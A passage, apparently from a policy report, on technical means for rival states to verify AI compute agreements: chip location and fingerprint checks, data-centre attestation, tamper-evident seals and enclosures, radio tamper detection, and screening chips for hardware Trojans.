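|---|---|---|
| What the checker wants to know | Whether a chip has gone to a forbidden country | Whether a chip is in a declared building, and what it is running |
| Chips that matter | US-controlled chips abroad | Large numbers of chips on both sides, including those at home |
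| Who receives the evidence | The exporter and the US government | Each rival |
| Likely opponent | Smugglers and dishonest resellers | A state with its own chip laboratories |
| Useful result | Leads for investigators, higher costs for smugglers | A high chance of detecting any important violation |

A chip's location reveals little about its use. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might run regional cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. A ping would take the same time in both cases. Finding out what the chip is running would require attestation or another kind of monitoring.

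Location checks that are accurate enough for export controls may also be too coarse for verifying commitments between rivals. An error of 32 km rarely matters when the question is whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but a chip in a hidden data centre across town from a declared one could pass the same check. To measure distances this short, the verifier would need servers close to the site, probably on the prover's territory, and would have to protect them from the prover.

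Reciprocity is harder still, because Nvidia's requirement helps American officials follow American technology abroad but gives China no evidence about the chips in a data centre in Virginia. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigned for the Chip Security Act, answered fears of surveillance by stressing that companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This may reassure an American company's ordinary customers, but a Chinese ministry would probably see little difference between the company and the government that can demand its records.

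Location checks could still help rivals guard against hidden data centres. If every registered chip had to answer regularly from a declared region, the prover would find it harder to move thousands of those chips to a distant secret site. The checks would not cover unregistered chips, and they would work only as long as each answer really came from the registered chip.

### Recognising the chip without its key

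Someone who copied the secret key out of a chip could leave a decoy at the approved site to answer the pings and move the real chip elsewhere. Tee and Happel propose relying on the small random differences that manufacturing leaves between chips of the same model, instead of on the key. A measurement of these differences, called a physically unclonable function (PUF), can serve as a fingerprint.

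In this scheme, a registrar registers each chip before its sale by running a fingerprinting program on it with many different starting numbers, called seeds, and storing the results. Later, a trusted server sends the chip a seed it has not sent before, so that a cheater cannot replay an old answer. The chip runs the program with that seed and returns the result, and the server checks whether the fingerprint matches and the answer arrived in time.

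The program makes the GPU's many processing units race to increase a shared counter. Tiny differences between chips affect the order in which the units reach it. The seed determines which part of each unit participates and how long it waits before each round.

Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs that they rented through a cloud service. They ran it ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. Eight of every ten runs served as the registered fingerprints and the other two as tests. A single test run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. When they took the better match from a pair of test runs, they identified the right chip every time. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval for the paired result extends down to 98.5%. At that rate, a check of 100,000 chips would misidentify 1,500, and the error rate could be higher in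 a large population because more chips would resemble one another.

Another difficulty is that each run took about 2.9 seconds, while the distance calculation depends on milliseconds. A cheater who made the program run just 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of up to 2,900 km. Tee and Happel acknowledge this kind of risk. They also want to know whether a chip's fingerprint stays stable when the chip is moved, switched off and on, or changes temperature, and whether an attacker could simulate a chip well enough to answer without it. They suggest, among other things, developing many fingerprinting programs, so that a cheater who had defeated the known ones could still face a new one in the next round.

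Alpay and Alpay use a different fingerprint, based on how long each part of a GPU takes to reach different regions of memory. On one chip, the pattern hardly changed during six hours at full load. Their classifier told two chips apart with 100% accuracy, but the chips were different products, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000. The result does not show that the method can distinguish two chips of the same model, which is what a prover would naturally use to replace a monitored chip. The timings were more useful for identifying a chip's type. For example, they revealed that the B200 is made of two joined pieces of silicon, so an operator would have trouble passing off an older V100 as a B200.

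Fingerprints would reduce dependence on the manufacturer's keys, but rivals would have to agree on who registers the chips. A verifier could not rely on fingerprints the prover supplied, so its staff would probably have to be present when each chip was measured, including chips already in service. A fingerprint can identify the silicon, but it does not prove which firmware or model the chip is running. Alpay and Alpay consider the manufacturer's attestation the stronger tool wherever a trusted TEE is available.

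### Attesting a whole data centre

Aarne wants to join these features into a system that covers an entire data centre. The operator would combine attestations from the site's components with evidence from physical security measures, such as tamper-evident cameras that third parties could access and door controls whose records they could verify. An outsider could then check how the site was configured and what it was running.

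Ideally, the system would let an operator prove a claim about a model, such as its general architecture, without revealing its weights or all of its code. Aarne suggests that under an international agreement, a state might prove that it runs a model with particular safeguards against misuse. It might also prove that the model has a human-readable chain of thought, a written record of intermediate reasoning that some researchers want to make compulsory.

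The physical evidence would make the digital evidence more believable. A physical attack on a TEE requires access to the hardware, so continuous footage of a closed server supports the reports it signs. Door and delivery records might also reveal machines that never send reports. The cameras would need protection too, and they could miss an attack on a server that was already compromised when it left the factory. Enclosures that reveal an intrusion could further protect individual machines, but neither cameras nor enclosures would help if the manufacturer had kept a copy of the keys.

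Data-centre operators have commercial reasons to develop such a system, since it could win customers' trust and show regulators continuously that a company is meeting its security requirements. Much of the technology exists in some form, but Aarne thinks the system still needs research on protocols and physical security, as well as precise standards. Until those standards exist, governments cannot require verifiable data centres by law or in an agreement.

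## How can an enclosure reveal that someone has opened it?

The simplest way to protect a monitor in the prover's building is to put it in a box and seal the lid. Nuclear inspectors have relied on seals for decades, and the IAEA verified more than 17,000 of them in 2021, according to Jennifer Wagman's *Small device, big effect* (2022). Some secured nuclear material, and others secured the agency's own cameras, which stay in the host's building between visits, as a verification device would.

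### Seals in nuclear safeguards

A seal must show that someone has opened it and be hard to replace with a new one. The IAEA's traditional seal, in use since the 1960s, is a coin-sized metal capsule on a loop of wire. The inspector passes the wire around the item, threads it into the capsule and snaps on a cap. According to the IAEA, each seal has a number and a unique marking, which inspectors record before applying it. On a later visit, an inspector checks the wire, cuts it and takes the seal back to Vienna, where staff compare the markings with the record.

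Inspectors can check a newer seal, made of aluminium and polycarbonate, on site. An inspector takes three reference photographs at installation and, at the next visit, uses a special reader to take new ones for comparison. The IAEA planned to use the seal more widely from 2023 and eventually to retire the metal capsule.

Seals have done badly when specialists tried to defeat them, that is, to open them without leaving signs an inspector would notice. A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States devised 289 attacks on a large collection of seals, with at least one attack for each, and all the seals failed quickly against low-tech methods (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, 2002). Expensive seals were not reliably better than cheap ones. *Nuclear safeguards and security* (Johnston, Warner and colleagues, 2005) reported the same result for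 at least 20 seals then in use for nuclear purposes.

Those tests predate the IAEA's newer seal. They also show what experts can do to one seal at a time, while a prover with a large secret project might have to open hundreds. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a study of the FlexHEG processor, Petrie and Aarne (2025) think that tampering with a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators unnoticed would probably be difficult, even with imperfect seals. Tampering would be easier if the prover had found a method that inspectors never notice.

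Many of the weaknesses are fixable. The Los Alamos team found that simple changes to a seal, or to how people use it, could improve it dramatically, but that users almost never made them. Johnston (2001), in *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management*, noted that few seals seemed to be designed for disarmament. One remedy is to have testers look for ways to defeat a seal while it is still being designed. *Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems* describes an adhesive label seal developed this way. The process finds flaws early but costs more and takes longer.

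Under a treaty, inspectors may have to let the host's staff attach the seal while they watch, so they can't be certain that it is the right seal or that it is properly closed. For AI hardware, the verifier should probably insist on attaching its own seals.

A seal can also give a false alarm. *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (White, Parada and colleagues, 2024) describes a transparent seal from Sandia National Laboratories containing coloured beads that turn black when air gets in, so an inspector can see a break-in at a glance. Of 83 prototypes, one turned black soon after assembly and four more did so when the team inserted the wire. The rubbery plugs around the wire also made some seals darken over three or four months at room temperature, enough for an inspector to suspect tampering. At 55 °C the darkening was visible within four days, so a seal near hot AI chips would need to tolerate heat better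 than these prototypes did.

### Storing a secret instead of an alarm

Johnston and colleagues traced many of the failures to the fact that an ordinary seal, once opened, has to preserve the evidence until an inspector arrives, perhaps months later. In the meantime, the intruder can try to remove the evidence or fit a counterfeit seal.

They proposed storing "anti-evidence" instead. The verifier puts a secret into the seal at installation, and the seal erases the secret as soon as it detects an opening. The inspector later asks for the secret. If it is missing or wrong, someone has opened the enclosure. Building a perfect copy of the hardware doesn't help an intruder, because only the verifier knows what secret the copy should contain.

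The Time Trap, a prototype, cost less than $8 in parts. When someone opens the container, the device displays the time and a code number for that minute, and it erases the data it would need to produce codes for later minutes. An inspector who opens the container at 10:05 should see 10:05 and the correct code. An earlier time or a wrong code means that somebody else opened it first.

An enclosure can also show a distant verifier that it is intact by regularly sending a short "All OK" message. Only the verifier knows what the next message should be, and if an intruder blocks it, its absence alerts the verifier. A verification device can use the private key that signs its reports for the same purpose. If the enclosure erases the key when it detects an intruder, a valid signature is also evidence that the enclosure is intact, provided it can detect intruders before they reach the key.

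### A wire mesh and a battery

Banks keep their most important cryptographic keys in *hardware security modules*, small computers inside a protective enclosure. In the classic design, a dense mesh of thin conductive tracks surrounds the circuit board. A circuit inside constantly measures the electrical resistance of the tracks and checks that it stays within a range set by the manufacturer, which has to be wide enough to allow for temperature changes and ageing. If a drill cuts a track, the resistance jumps, and the circuit erases the keys. The keys are quick to erase because they sit in memory that needs constant power.

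A battery keeps the circuit working when the module is in a truck or the building loses power. If the battery runs out, the module has to treat the loss of power as a break-in. Batteries also shorten a device's life, according to Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues in *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022). The enclosures are hard to manufacture because they require specialised equipment, according to *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*. A mesh also can't be opened for a repair and sealed again (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, *Anti-Tamper Radio*, 2021).

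Such modules have a much better record than seals. Petrie and Aarne know of no public break of the best current ones, which IBM and a company called Private Machines sell, although an older IBM module was broken. They still think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. The manufacturers publish little about the modules' defences, so a prover would have trouble checking one for backdoors.

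### What a Level 4 certificate covers

The US standard for these modules, FIPS 140-3, has four security levels. From Level 3 upwards, a module must detect physical attacks and respond by erasing its keys. Level 4, the highest, requires an envelope that detects penetration from any direction. It also requires the module to shut down or erase its secrets when the voltage or temperature leaves the normal range, since an attacker may use abnormal conditions to make a chip malfunction.

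Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices on sale with the top rating, Level 4, in April 2025. One well-known example is IBM's 4769 card, which, according to IBM (2021), detects and responds to both physical access and changes in voltage and temperature. The card earned its rating under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2. NIST's *Certificate #4079* now has "historical" status because the agency retired that standard, not because anyone broke the card. The certificate lists "mitigation of other attacks" as not applicable. That category covered attacks FIPS 140-2 had no tests for, such as working out a key from a chip's power use.

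A Level 4 certificate would be useful evidence about an AI verification device, but it would leave several of the rivals' questions unanswered. It covers a design that a laboratory has examined, so it can't rule out that a manufacturer altered the unit in the prover's building. It also gives only a pass or a fail, with no estimate of what an attack would cost a state with its own chip laboratories. A module could protect its signing key perfectly and still sign false readings from a sensor whose input the prover has manipulated. China also may not accept a certificate from NIST, a US government agency.

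### An envelope that generates its own key

Like the chips in the previous section, an enclosure can have a fingerprint, or PUF, that comes from manufacturing differences. The device measures its enclosure each time it starts and calculates a key from the result. According to *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025), the main advantage is that the owner can switch the device off completely, because the key doesn't have to be stored in battery-powered memory.

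The best-documented example is B-TREPID, a flexible envelope about 18.5 by 9 cm and 0.3 mm thick that wraps around a circuit board. It has two layers separated by a thin insulator, each with 16 copper electrodes a tenth of a millimetre wide. Where electrodes from the two layers cross, they store a little electric charge, and the amount (the *capacitance*) depends on tiny irregularities in the copper and the insulator.

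The device groups the 16 electrodes of one layer into 8 pairs and measures the difference in capacitance within each pair against each of the 16 electrodes of the other layer. It uses these differences instead of the 256 individual capacitances because those partly reflect conditions that a whole production batch shares. The 8 × 16 = 128 differences contain an estimated maximum of 560 bits of randomness. A hole 0.3 mm wide destroys two electrodes and removes about 80 of those bits.

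To turn the differences into a key, the device divides the range of possible values into intervals and gives each interval a symbol. Suppose a difference measures 12 femtofarads (a femtofarad is a quadrillionth of a farad) when the manufacturer closes the envelope, which puts it in the interval from 10 to 20. The device stores a correction of +3, which moves the value to the middle of the interval so that small changes in either direction don't alter the symbol. If the next measurement is 13.5, the corrected value is 16.5, and the symbol stays the same.

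Temperature changes can use up that margin. Garb and colleagues analysed measurements from COVER, a related enclosure that protects one side of a board. Random noise had a standard deviation of only 1.7 femtofarads, but warming the enclosure from 20 °C to 60 °C shifted most of the differences by up to about 9 femtofarads, and one by about 20. So the device also needs an error-correcting code, which can recover the original key when some symbols are wrong.

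A code that corrects for the effects of heat may also correct for the effects of drilling. Garb and colleagues tried to separate the two with a *wiretap code*, which mixes extra randomness into the data. The device can then recover the key from an intact envelope, even a warm one, but not from a drilled one. In simulations based on the measured data, the device used a 306-bit secret, and an attacker with a damaged envelope still faced 100 bits of uncertainty, or about 2^100 possibilities. The designers still have to show that the code can do this in the field, over years and at higher temperatures.

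If someone damages the envelope while the power is off, the device doesn't need to respond until it next starts. It then calculates the wrong key, so it can't decrypt its other secrets or sign a valid report. While the device is running, however, the key is already in its memory. Petrie and Aarne warn that generating the key may take seconds, while a fast attack may require a response within milliseconds. Designers therefore add faster sensors for when the device is on.

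### Radio waves inside the case

A mesh or envelope has to cover the whole surface of what it protects, but radio waves can fill a metal case using only a couple of antennas. The signal bounces off the walls, boards and cables, and reaches the receiving antenna stronger at some frequencies and weaker at others. An object that enters the case disturbs this pattern.

Staat and colleagues first record the pattern while they know the case is intact. Later, at each frequency, they compare the signal's new strength *a* with its original strength *b*:

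*d* = 1 − 2*ab* / (*a*² + *b*²).

If the strengths match, *d* is zero. If the signal has fallen to half its original strength, *d* is 0.2, and it approaches 1 as the difference grows. The deviation from the baseline is the average of *d* over 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 gigahertz. If this deviation exceeds a chosen threshold, the monitor raises an alarm and the computer deletes its secrets. Like a mesh, the system needs a battery and must treat a power cut as a break-in.

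To test what the system could detect, the team had a robot lower metal needles through holes in the lid of a case. In an empty aluminium box, the system detected a needle 0.1 mm thick once the tip was 16 mm inside. The team then ran a ten-day test on a working Dell server, using a 1 mm needle that went 40 mm deep. The server's fans were running, and its processor load swung between idle and full about every three hours.

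The running server disturbed its own baseline, because fans move and metal expands as it warms. To compensate, Staat and colleagues took 300 readings of the untampered server under varying load and discarded the 30% of frequencies that fluctuated most. They set the alarm threshold just high enough that no untampered reading triggered it. The system then detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 holes, depending on the day. When radio chips that cost less than $5 each replaced the laboratory instrument, it detected the needle at 90 to 108 holes.

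All 117 holes were in the part of the server that the antennas covered well. About 50 other usable holes were in places where the radio was much less sensitive, and protecting them would require more antennas. Detection was also weaker near the walls of the case. There were no false alarms in those ten days, but a hotter week or an ageing fan could push a later reading over the threshold. The system could gradually update its baseline to account for such changes, but the team warns that this might create a new way to attack it. They tested only metal needles, which radio detects more easily than plastic.

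### A surface that changes the echoes

In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025), Shaygan Tabar, Kortz and colleagues added a panel with 64 small reflectors to a desktop computer's case. Software can switch each reflector between two states, which changes how radio waves bounce around inside the case. They inserted a 0.3 mm needle 20 mm deep at 250 positions.

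The radio detected the needle at every position when it used 7 gigahertz of spectrum. A signal that wide can interfere with other radio services and conflict with regulations, so the team also tried bands only 20 megahertz wide. In one of these bands, with the panel in a fixed state, the system missed 77% of the insertions.

They then tested the effect of a cooling fan, again in a narrow band. The "random" rows are averages over 50 random settings of the panel. For the "tuned" rows, software searched for the setting in which the running fan disturbed the signal least.

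| Panel setting | Fan during test | Fan when threshold was set | False alarms | Missed needles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Off | Off | 0% | 24% |
| Random | On | Off | 83% | 7% |
| Random | On | On | 0% | 77% |
| Tuned | On | Off | 2.4% | 20% |
| Tuned | On | On | 0% | 23% |

With random settings, the team had to choose between constant false alarms and missing most of the needles. Tuning the panel largely removed the fan's effect, but the system still missed about a fifth of the insertions. The 2.4% false alarm rate means that 6 of 250 untampered readings set off the alarm. At one reading per second, a device with that rate would give a false alarm about every 42 seconds.

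The panel also helps against a prover who has practised on an identical computer. Staat and colleagues had assumed that nobody could predict how an intrusion would change the radio pattern, but Shaygan Tabar and colleagues assumed that an attacker could predict the change and try to mask it. If the panel keeps switching between secret settings, the attacker doesn't know which change to mask. In the frequency bands where the panel had the most influence, the switching kept the share of missed insertions below 10%. This protection depends on the settings staying secret, so the panel's controller has to be inside the protected case.

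### Fingerprinting a whole room

Inspectors can also use radio to check a room from another country. *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments* (Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues, 2023) proposes this for nuclear arms control, where one state might need to show, without letting inspectors back into the bunker, that stored warheads have not moved.

The verifier visits once and installs two antennas and 20 small metal mirrors on motors. With the room sealed, it turns the mirrors to many random combinations of angles, records the radio pattern for each, and keeps the list secret. The verifier then regularly sends one of the secret combinations from home, and the prover must set the mirrors and return the pattern within a short time. If the pattern matches the recorded one, the verifier accepts the answer and never uses that combination again. The verifier can also send combinations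 it has not recorded, so the prover can't tell which answers it will check.

The team built a prototype in a steel shipping container full of empty drums and ran it for four weeks. Readings drifted with temperature and humidity, so the team set the threshold at three standard deviations above the average drift. Moving one drum by about a millimetre was enough to push the readings past it.

A cheater might try to learn the right answers in advance and then empty the room. The mirrors have at least 8^20 usefully different combinations, about a billion billion, which is too many to record, but a machine-learning model could predict patterns that nobody had recorded. Tobisch and colleagues trained several models and estimated that the best would need about 11 million examples to defeat 20 mirrors, which would take around eight weeks of continuous measurement to collect. With 16 mirrors, two weeks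 would be enough. A store that must stay sealed for years would therefore need more mirrors, and a prover with better models than those of 2023 might need fewer examples.

The method helps rivals because the verifier doesn't have to trust any sensor at the site. The paper lists data centres among the possible uses, but the method relies on nothing in the room moving, and a working data centre has fans, technicians and doors that move. It would be better suited to a locked store of AI chips that an agreement had taken out of service.

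### From a small card to an AI server

Bank modules are small and produce little heat. IBM's 4767 card draws at most about 23 watts, while an Nvidia B200 accelerator can give off 1,200. At that rate, the 72 accelerators in Nvidia's NVL72 rack would produce about 86 kilowatts, not counting the heat from processors and network equipment. The cooling system has to carry all of this heat through the boundary that is supposed to keep intruders out.

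Petrie and Aarne discuss several ways to let heat out of the enclosure. The enclosure could fit between the chip and its cooling plate, but it would have to be very thin and conduct heat very well. If it also surrounded the cooling plate, air or liquid would have to carry the heat out. For air, they suggest a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path into the enclosure, with radio sensing to detect changes in its shape. For liquid, pipes could pass through a similar barrier, or coolant could circulate in a closed loop inside and transfer its heat to a second loop at the wall, so that no liquid crossed the boundary.

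A server's size makes it harder to protect with an envelope. The server in the radio experiment measured 45 by 76 by 9 cm, so its surface is about 54 times the area of the B-TREPID envelope. The laboratory circuit takes 50 milliseconds to measure all the differences in the B-TREPID envelope. At the same density of electrodes, it would take about 2.7 seconds for the server, unless several circuits measured in parallel. Every power cable, network link and pipe also needs an opening in the envelope.

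Vibration and changing temperatures will make it harder to set the alarm threshold. A single fan disrupted the narrow-band radio in a desktop computer. An air-cooled AI server has many powerful fans, and the moving coolant in a liquid-cooled one might also disturb the radio pattern. Experiments on AI servers under real workloads would show how sensitive the detector remains when the threshold is high enough to prevent false alarms.

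The designer must also decide how much to enclose. FlexHEG's *Secure Enclosure* could surround one chip, a circuit board, a tray of several accelerators, a rack or an entire data centre. A chip-sized enclosure leaves an attacker little room to work and can be installed early in the supply chain, but the manufacturer has to help design it. A rack-sized one is quicker to develop because it can follow standard dimensions, and the cables between its servers stay inside. Data that leave any enclosure need encryption, or an attacker could read them.

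Larger enclosures need to be opened for repairs more often. Suppose each accelerator has a 5% chance per year of a fault that someone must repair by hand. An enclosure with 8 accelerators then has a 34% chance of needing at least one repair in a year, and one with 72 has a 98% chance. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators, so that a sealed rack can keep working after a few failures. This is easier in an NVL72, where accelerators connect through central switches, than in Google's TPU clusters, where each chip passes data to its neighbours and a failed chip leaves a gap in the network.

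Radio sensing has an advantage here because technicians can open the case, make the repair and record a new baseline. But if the verifier isn't watching, the prover could install something during the repair, and the new baseline would include it. Seals and PUF envelopes have the same weakness whenever someone replaces them. So an enclosure can reduce the number of inspections, but the verifier still needs to watch whenever it is legitimately open.

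Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for a device that only reports. They expect it to be simpler and perhaps faster to build than a tamper-responsive one, since it probably needs no battery. A PUF enclosure falls between the two, because damage destroys the key but doesn't necessarily stop the accelerator. For a device that enforces rules, Petrie and Aarne suggest spreading several independent sensors through a tamper-responsive enclosure, so that defeating just one would not be enough.

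At least one company, TamperSec, is trying to build enclosures for AI hardware. According to a recruitment post by jonathan h, it is developing tamper detection that uses sensor layers and conductive traces, and its product prevents even nanometre-scale changes to AI chips. TamperSec does not appear to have published test results, so outsiders can't yet judge how small an intrusion its enclosures detect or how often they give false alarms.

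## Can two rivals inspect a chip well enough to share it?

An intact enclosure shows that nobody has altered the chip since it was sealed inside, but it doesn't show whether the chip was malicious to begin with. Suppose two rivals want every verification device to contain the same small chip, which hashes records and signs the results. Both must be satisfied with the chip before they can share it. The verifier fears a hardware Trojan that would make the chip sign false hashes, while the prover fears one that would leak customer data through the signatures.

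Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues knew of no reported hardware Trojan outside research when they surveyed the problem for a German government agency in *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (2023). Public accusations have mostly ended in claims and denials, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors*. For example, the supposed victims strongly denied a 2018 report that Chinese spies had implanted backdoors in computer circuit boards. This record is only weakly reassuring, because a successful Trojan would stay hidden. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers a compromised supply chain the more serious threat from states, since one malicious change can reach every chip in a production run.

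### From design to delivery

Engineers first describe the chip's logic in a *hardware description language*, a kind of programming language for circuits. A dishonest designer can build a backdoor into this description. The designer can also understate the chip's speed, which would lead a verifier to underestimate the prover's computing power.

Most companies buy parts of the description from outside suppliers as ready-made blocks, such as memory controllers, which may contain functions the buyer doesn't know about. Software then converts the description into a *netlist*, a list of logic gates and their connections, and finally into a *layout*, a drawing of every layer of the chip. Some companies hire an external design house for these steps. The design house may be the first outsider to see the full design, and it often adds test circuits that give access to the chip's internal state. A dishonest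 design house could change the logic or leave that access open.

The layout goes to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. The foundry produces masks, which carry the pattern for each layer of the chip. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that someone who alters the layout file in transit, or the masks themselves, can affect every chip made from them. The foundry could also depart from the agreed process during fabrication.

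Other companies may then test and package the chip. As many as ten parties can access it before delivery, according to Flashbots' *ZTEE*, an essay on supply chains for secure hardware. A dishonest tester can let altered chips through, and anyone in the delivery chain could swap a good chip for a bad one.

The signing key is a separate risk. If a supplier loads it into the chip, examining the chip can't show whether the supplier kept a copy. Flashbots prefers a chip that generates its own key from electrical noise, ideally after it reaches the operator. For a shared chip, staff from both sides could watch this step, but they would still have to know that the circuit generating the key worked as claimed.

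### When suppliers collude

A change is harder to find when several suppliers cooperate to hide it. The NIST paper *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025) rates the severity of such collusion from 0 to 10. For hardware Trojans, it considers the designer, the manufacturer and the integrator, who combines the purchased blocks with the rest of the design. The score is 10 if all three collude, 8 if only the designer and integrator do, and 6 if only the manufacturer and integrator do.

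The designer matters most because it knows the chip well enough to hide a Trojan from ordinary tests. A manufacturer has to add hardware to a finished layout, which is easier to detect. The scores only rank the combinations, so a 10 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a 5. Nobody can add a Trojan circuit to the chip during testing, but Rekhi and colleagues also call that stage security-critical because a compromised test would let Trojans from earlier stages pass.

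The NIST framework is meant to help a buyer decide which stages are worth the cost of securing. Rivals have a harder problem, since a government might command every supplier on its territory. One side could design the chip and the other manufacture it, so that neither controls every stage. But either side could still compromise the chip on its own, and each would have to check the other's work.

### Reading the design

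Two rivals can start by publishing the chip's design, or showing it to each other in confidence, before anyone makes the chip. Projects such as OpenTitan already publish much of a security chip's design.

Publishing the final layout is harder because it depends on the foundry's *process design kit*, a confidential set of building blocks and rules for a particular production line. Flashbots reports that the most advanced open kit is for a 130-nanometre process, a chip generation about two decades old. (Smaller numbers mean newer generations with finer features.) Making the same chip at 130 instead of 28 nanometres can cost 20 times as much, and the chip can be 5 to 10 times worse in power use or speed. Industry practice also favours secrecy, since Common Criteria, a widely used security standard, gives credit to designs that are not public.

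Confidential disclosure could avoid some of these obstacles, but a company would have to show its most valuable designs to a rival state. Baker and colleagues suggest that the loss may be smaller than it seems, because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the intellectual property behind leading AI chips.

*Formal verification* can make the review more rigorous. Engineers state a property, such as "the private key never reaches an output pin", and prove mathematically that the design has it for every possible input, whereas ordinary tests can try only a small share of them. But the proof covers only the stated property. A proof that the key never reaches an output pin doesn't rule out the chip's power use revealing it.

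Formal verification is also difficult to apply to a complex chip. According to *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (2026), checking a design for ordinary mistakes may already take 80% of the design effort. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) surveys the use of language models to identify what needs protection, write tests and construct proofs. Such proofs could help rivals, because each side can check them with its own software without trusting the AI system that found them. The rivals would still have to agree on what to prove.

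Designers can also try to leave no room in the layout for a later change. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, four teams totalling 23 designers tried to protect layouts for a 7-nanometre process, while three experts tried to insert Trojans. Even the highly optimised layouts had some exploitable weaknesses.

### Comparing the chip with its design

A perfect design is useful only if the chip in the device matches it. A manufacturer could include a well-known open security block as a decoy and have other circuits perform its functions. Baker and colleagues therefore propose *hardware design attestation*, which compares a scan of the finished chip with the description of its design.

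A laboratory removes the chip's layers one by one and photographs each with an electron microscope. Analysts check whether the pictures match the claimed layout, then reconstruct the circuit from that layout and check that it matches the claimed netlist, with nothing extra. Chip companies already use such methods to investigate failures and patent disputes. The analysts could instead rerun the software that produced the layout, but this can take 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for a modern design, and the software may not give the same result twice.

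The best public test of the first step is Puschner, Moos and colleagues' *Red Team vs. Blue Team* from 2023. They had four real chips and the original layouts. Because they couldn't insert Trojans into finished silicon, one team changed the layout files, creating ten differences per chip. Four simulated extra logic cells in the chip (small standard circuits that each perform one logic operation), and six simulated replaced cells. A second team had to find the differences without knowing what or where they were.

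| Chip generation | Area examined | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2.1 mm² | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 1.8 mm² | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 1.1 mm² | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1.0 mm² | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes and missed three replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. The software analysis took another two to five hours per chip. Dirt caused some false alarms, and on the newest chip a single speck of dust could cover a whole row of cells, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. The researchers expected a clean room and a microscope built for imaging chips to improve the results.

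Dorschel and colleagues later analysed the same pictures with better software, which found all the changes and reduced the false alarms on three of the four chips. But their paper and the 2013 research on altered impurities in silicon imply that some malicious changes can look normal in an electron-microscope image, so a clean scan alone can't rule out a Trojan. For high-security chips, Dorschel and colleagues recommend avoiding cells that are hard to tell apart. They expect this to make the chips only slightly larger or slower.

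Scanning a whole AI accelerator would be a much larger job. Nvidia's H100 has an area of about 814 mm². At the rate for the 28-nanometre chip, one microscope would need about three and a half years to photograph a single layer, and the software would wrongly flag about 300,000 cells. The H100's features are also much finer than 28 nanometres, and modern chips can have up to 100 layers. Puschner and colleagues photographed only the bottom layer, where the cells are, so their comparison didn't check the wiring above it.

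Baker and colleagues suggest saving time by exposing a different layer in each of many copies of the chip, scanning several chips at once, and using machines with many electron beams. These methods require more equipment and destroy more chips. The laboratory could also scan only the part that holds the keys and signs the reports. If that part covered 1 mm², one layer would take about a day and a half at the 28-nanometre rate. The analysts would still have to show that no other part of the accelerator could bypass it.

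### Testing chips without destroying them

Electrical tests feed signals into a chip and check the outputs. They are quick enough to use on every chip, but manufacturers designed them to find accidental defects, and they miss many of those. The NSF workshop report finds that defective data-centre chips pass manufacturing tests at least ten times more often than the industry's targets allow. A Trojan would be harder to find, because its designer can make it stay inactive during ordinary tests.

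Electromagnetic measurements can reveal activity that doesn't appear in the chip's answers. For *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans*, Tahghigh and Salmani (2026) placed a probe over a small encryption circuit and recorded its emissions as it processed up to 1,000 different inputs. Their software grouped recordings with similar patterns. For each of four Trojans, the recordings made while the Trojan was active were clearly distinct from the others.

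This method doesn't need a chip already known to be good, which would help rivals who can't agree on one. However, the researchers built the Trojans themselves and knew which inputs would activate them. A verifier wouldn't know those inputs, and if the Trojan stays inactive during the test, there is no unusual emission to find. The software also treats groups with fewer than about 2–5% of the recordings as noise, so it could miss a Trojan that is rarely active. The circuit ran on a reprogrammable chip in a laboratory, and an AI accelerator would produce far more background activity.

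X-rays can examine a chip's structure without destroying it. Dorschel and colleagues note that current X-ray methods either need a synchrotron (a type of particle accelerator) or may not show enough detail. For now, inspection that destroys some of the chips gives a much better view.

### Destroying a random sample

Under a sampling scheme, the prover would deliver more chips than the devices need. The two sides would choose some at random, take them apart and install the rest. The supplier must not know in advance which chips will go to the laboratory, or it could make sure those were clean. Each side might want its own laboratory to examine part of the sample, since one laboratory could lie about its findings.

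The number of chips to destroy depends on where the Trojan entered. If somebody altered the design or a mask, every chip made from it has the same change, so examining a few closely should be enough. The difficulty is recognising the change, because comparing chips that all have it won't reveal it.

If somebody swapped individual chips during delivery, most chips would be genuine, so the sample has to be larger. Suppose 1% are fakes that the laboratory can always recognise. By the sampling formula used earlier for inspections, the laboratory must destroy about 300 chips for a 95% chance of finding a fake. At 36 hours of imaging per chip, this would take one microscope about 15 months, or ten microscopes about six weeks. Advanced electron microscopes can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each, according to Flashbots, so a state could afford the equipment, though skilled analysts may be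 harder to find.

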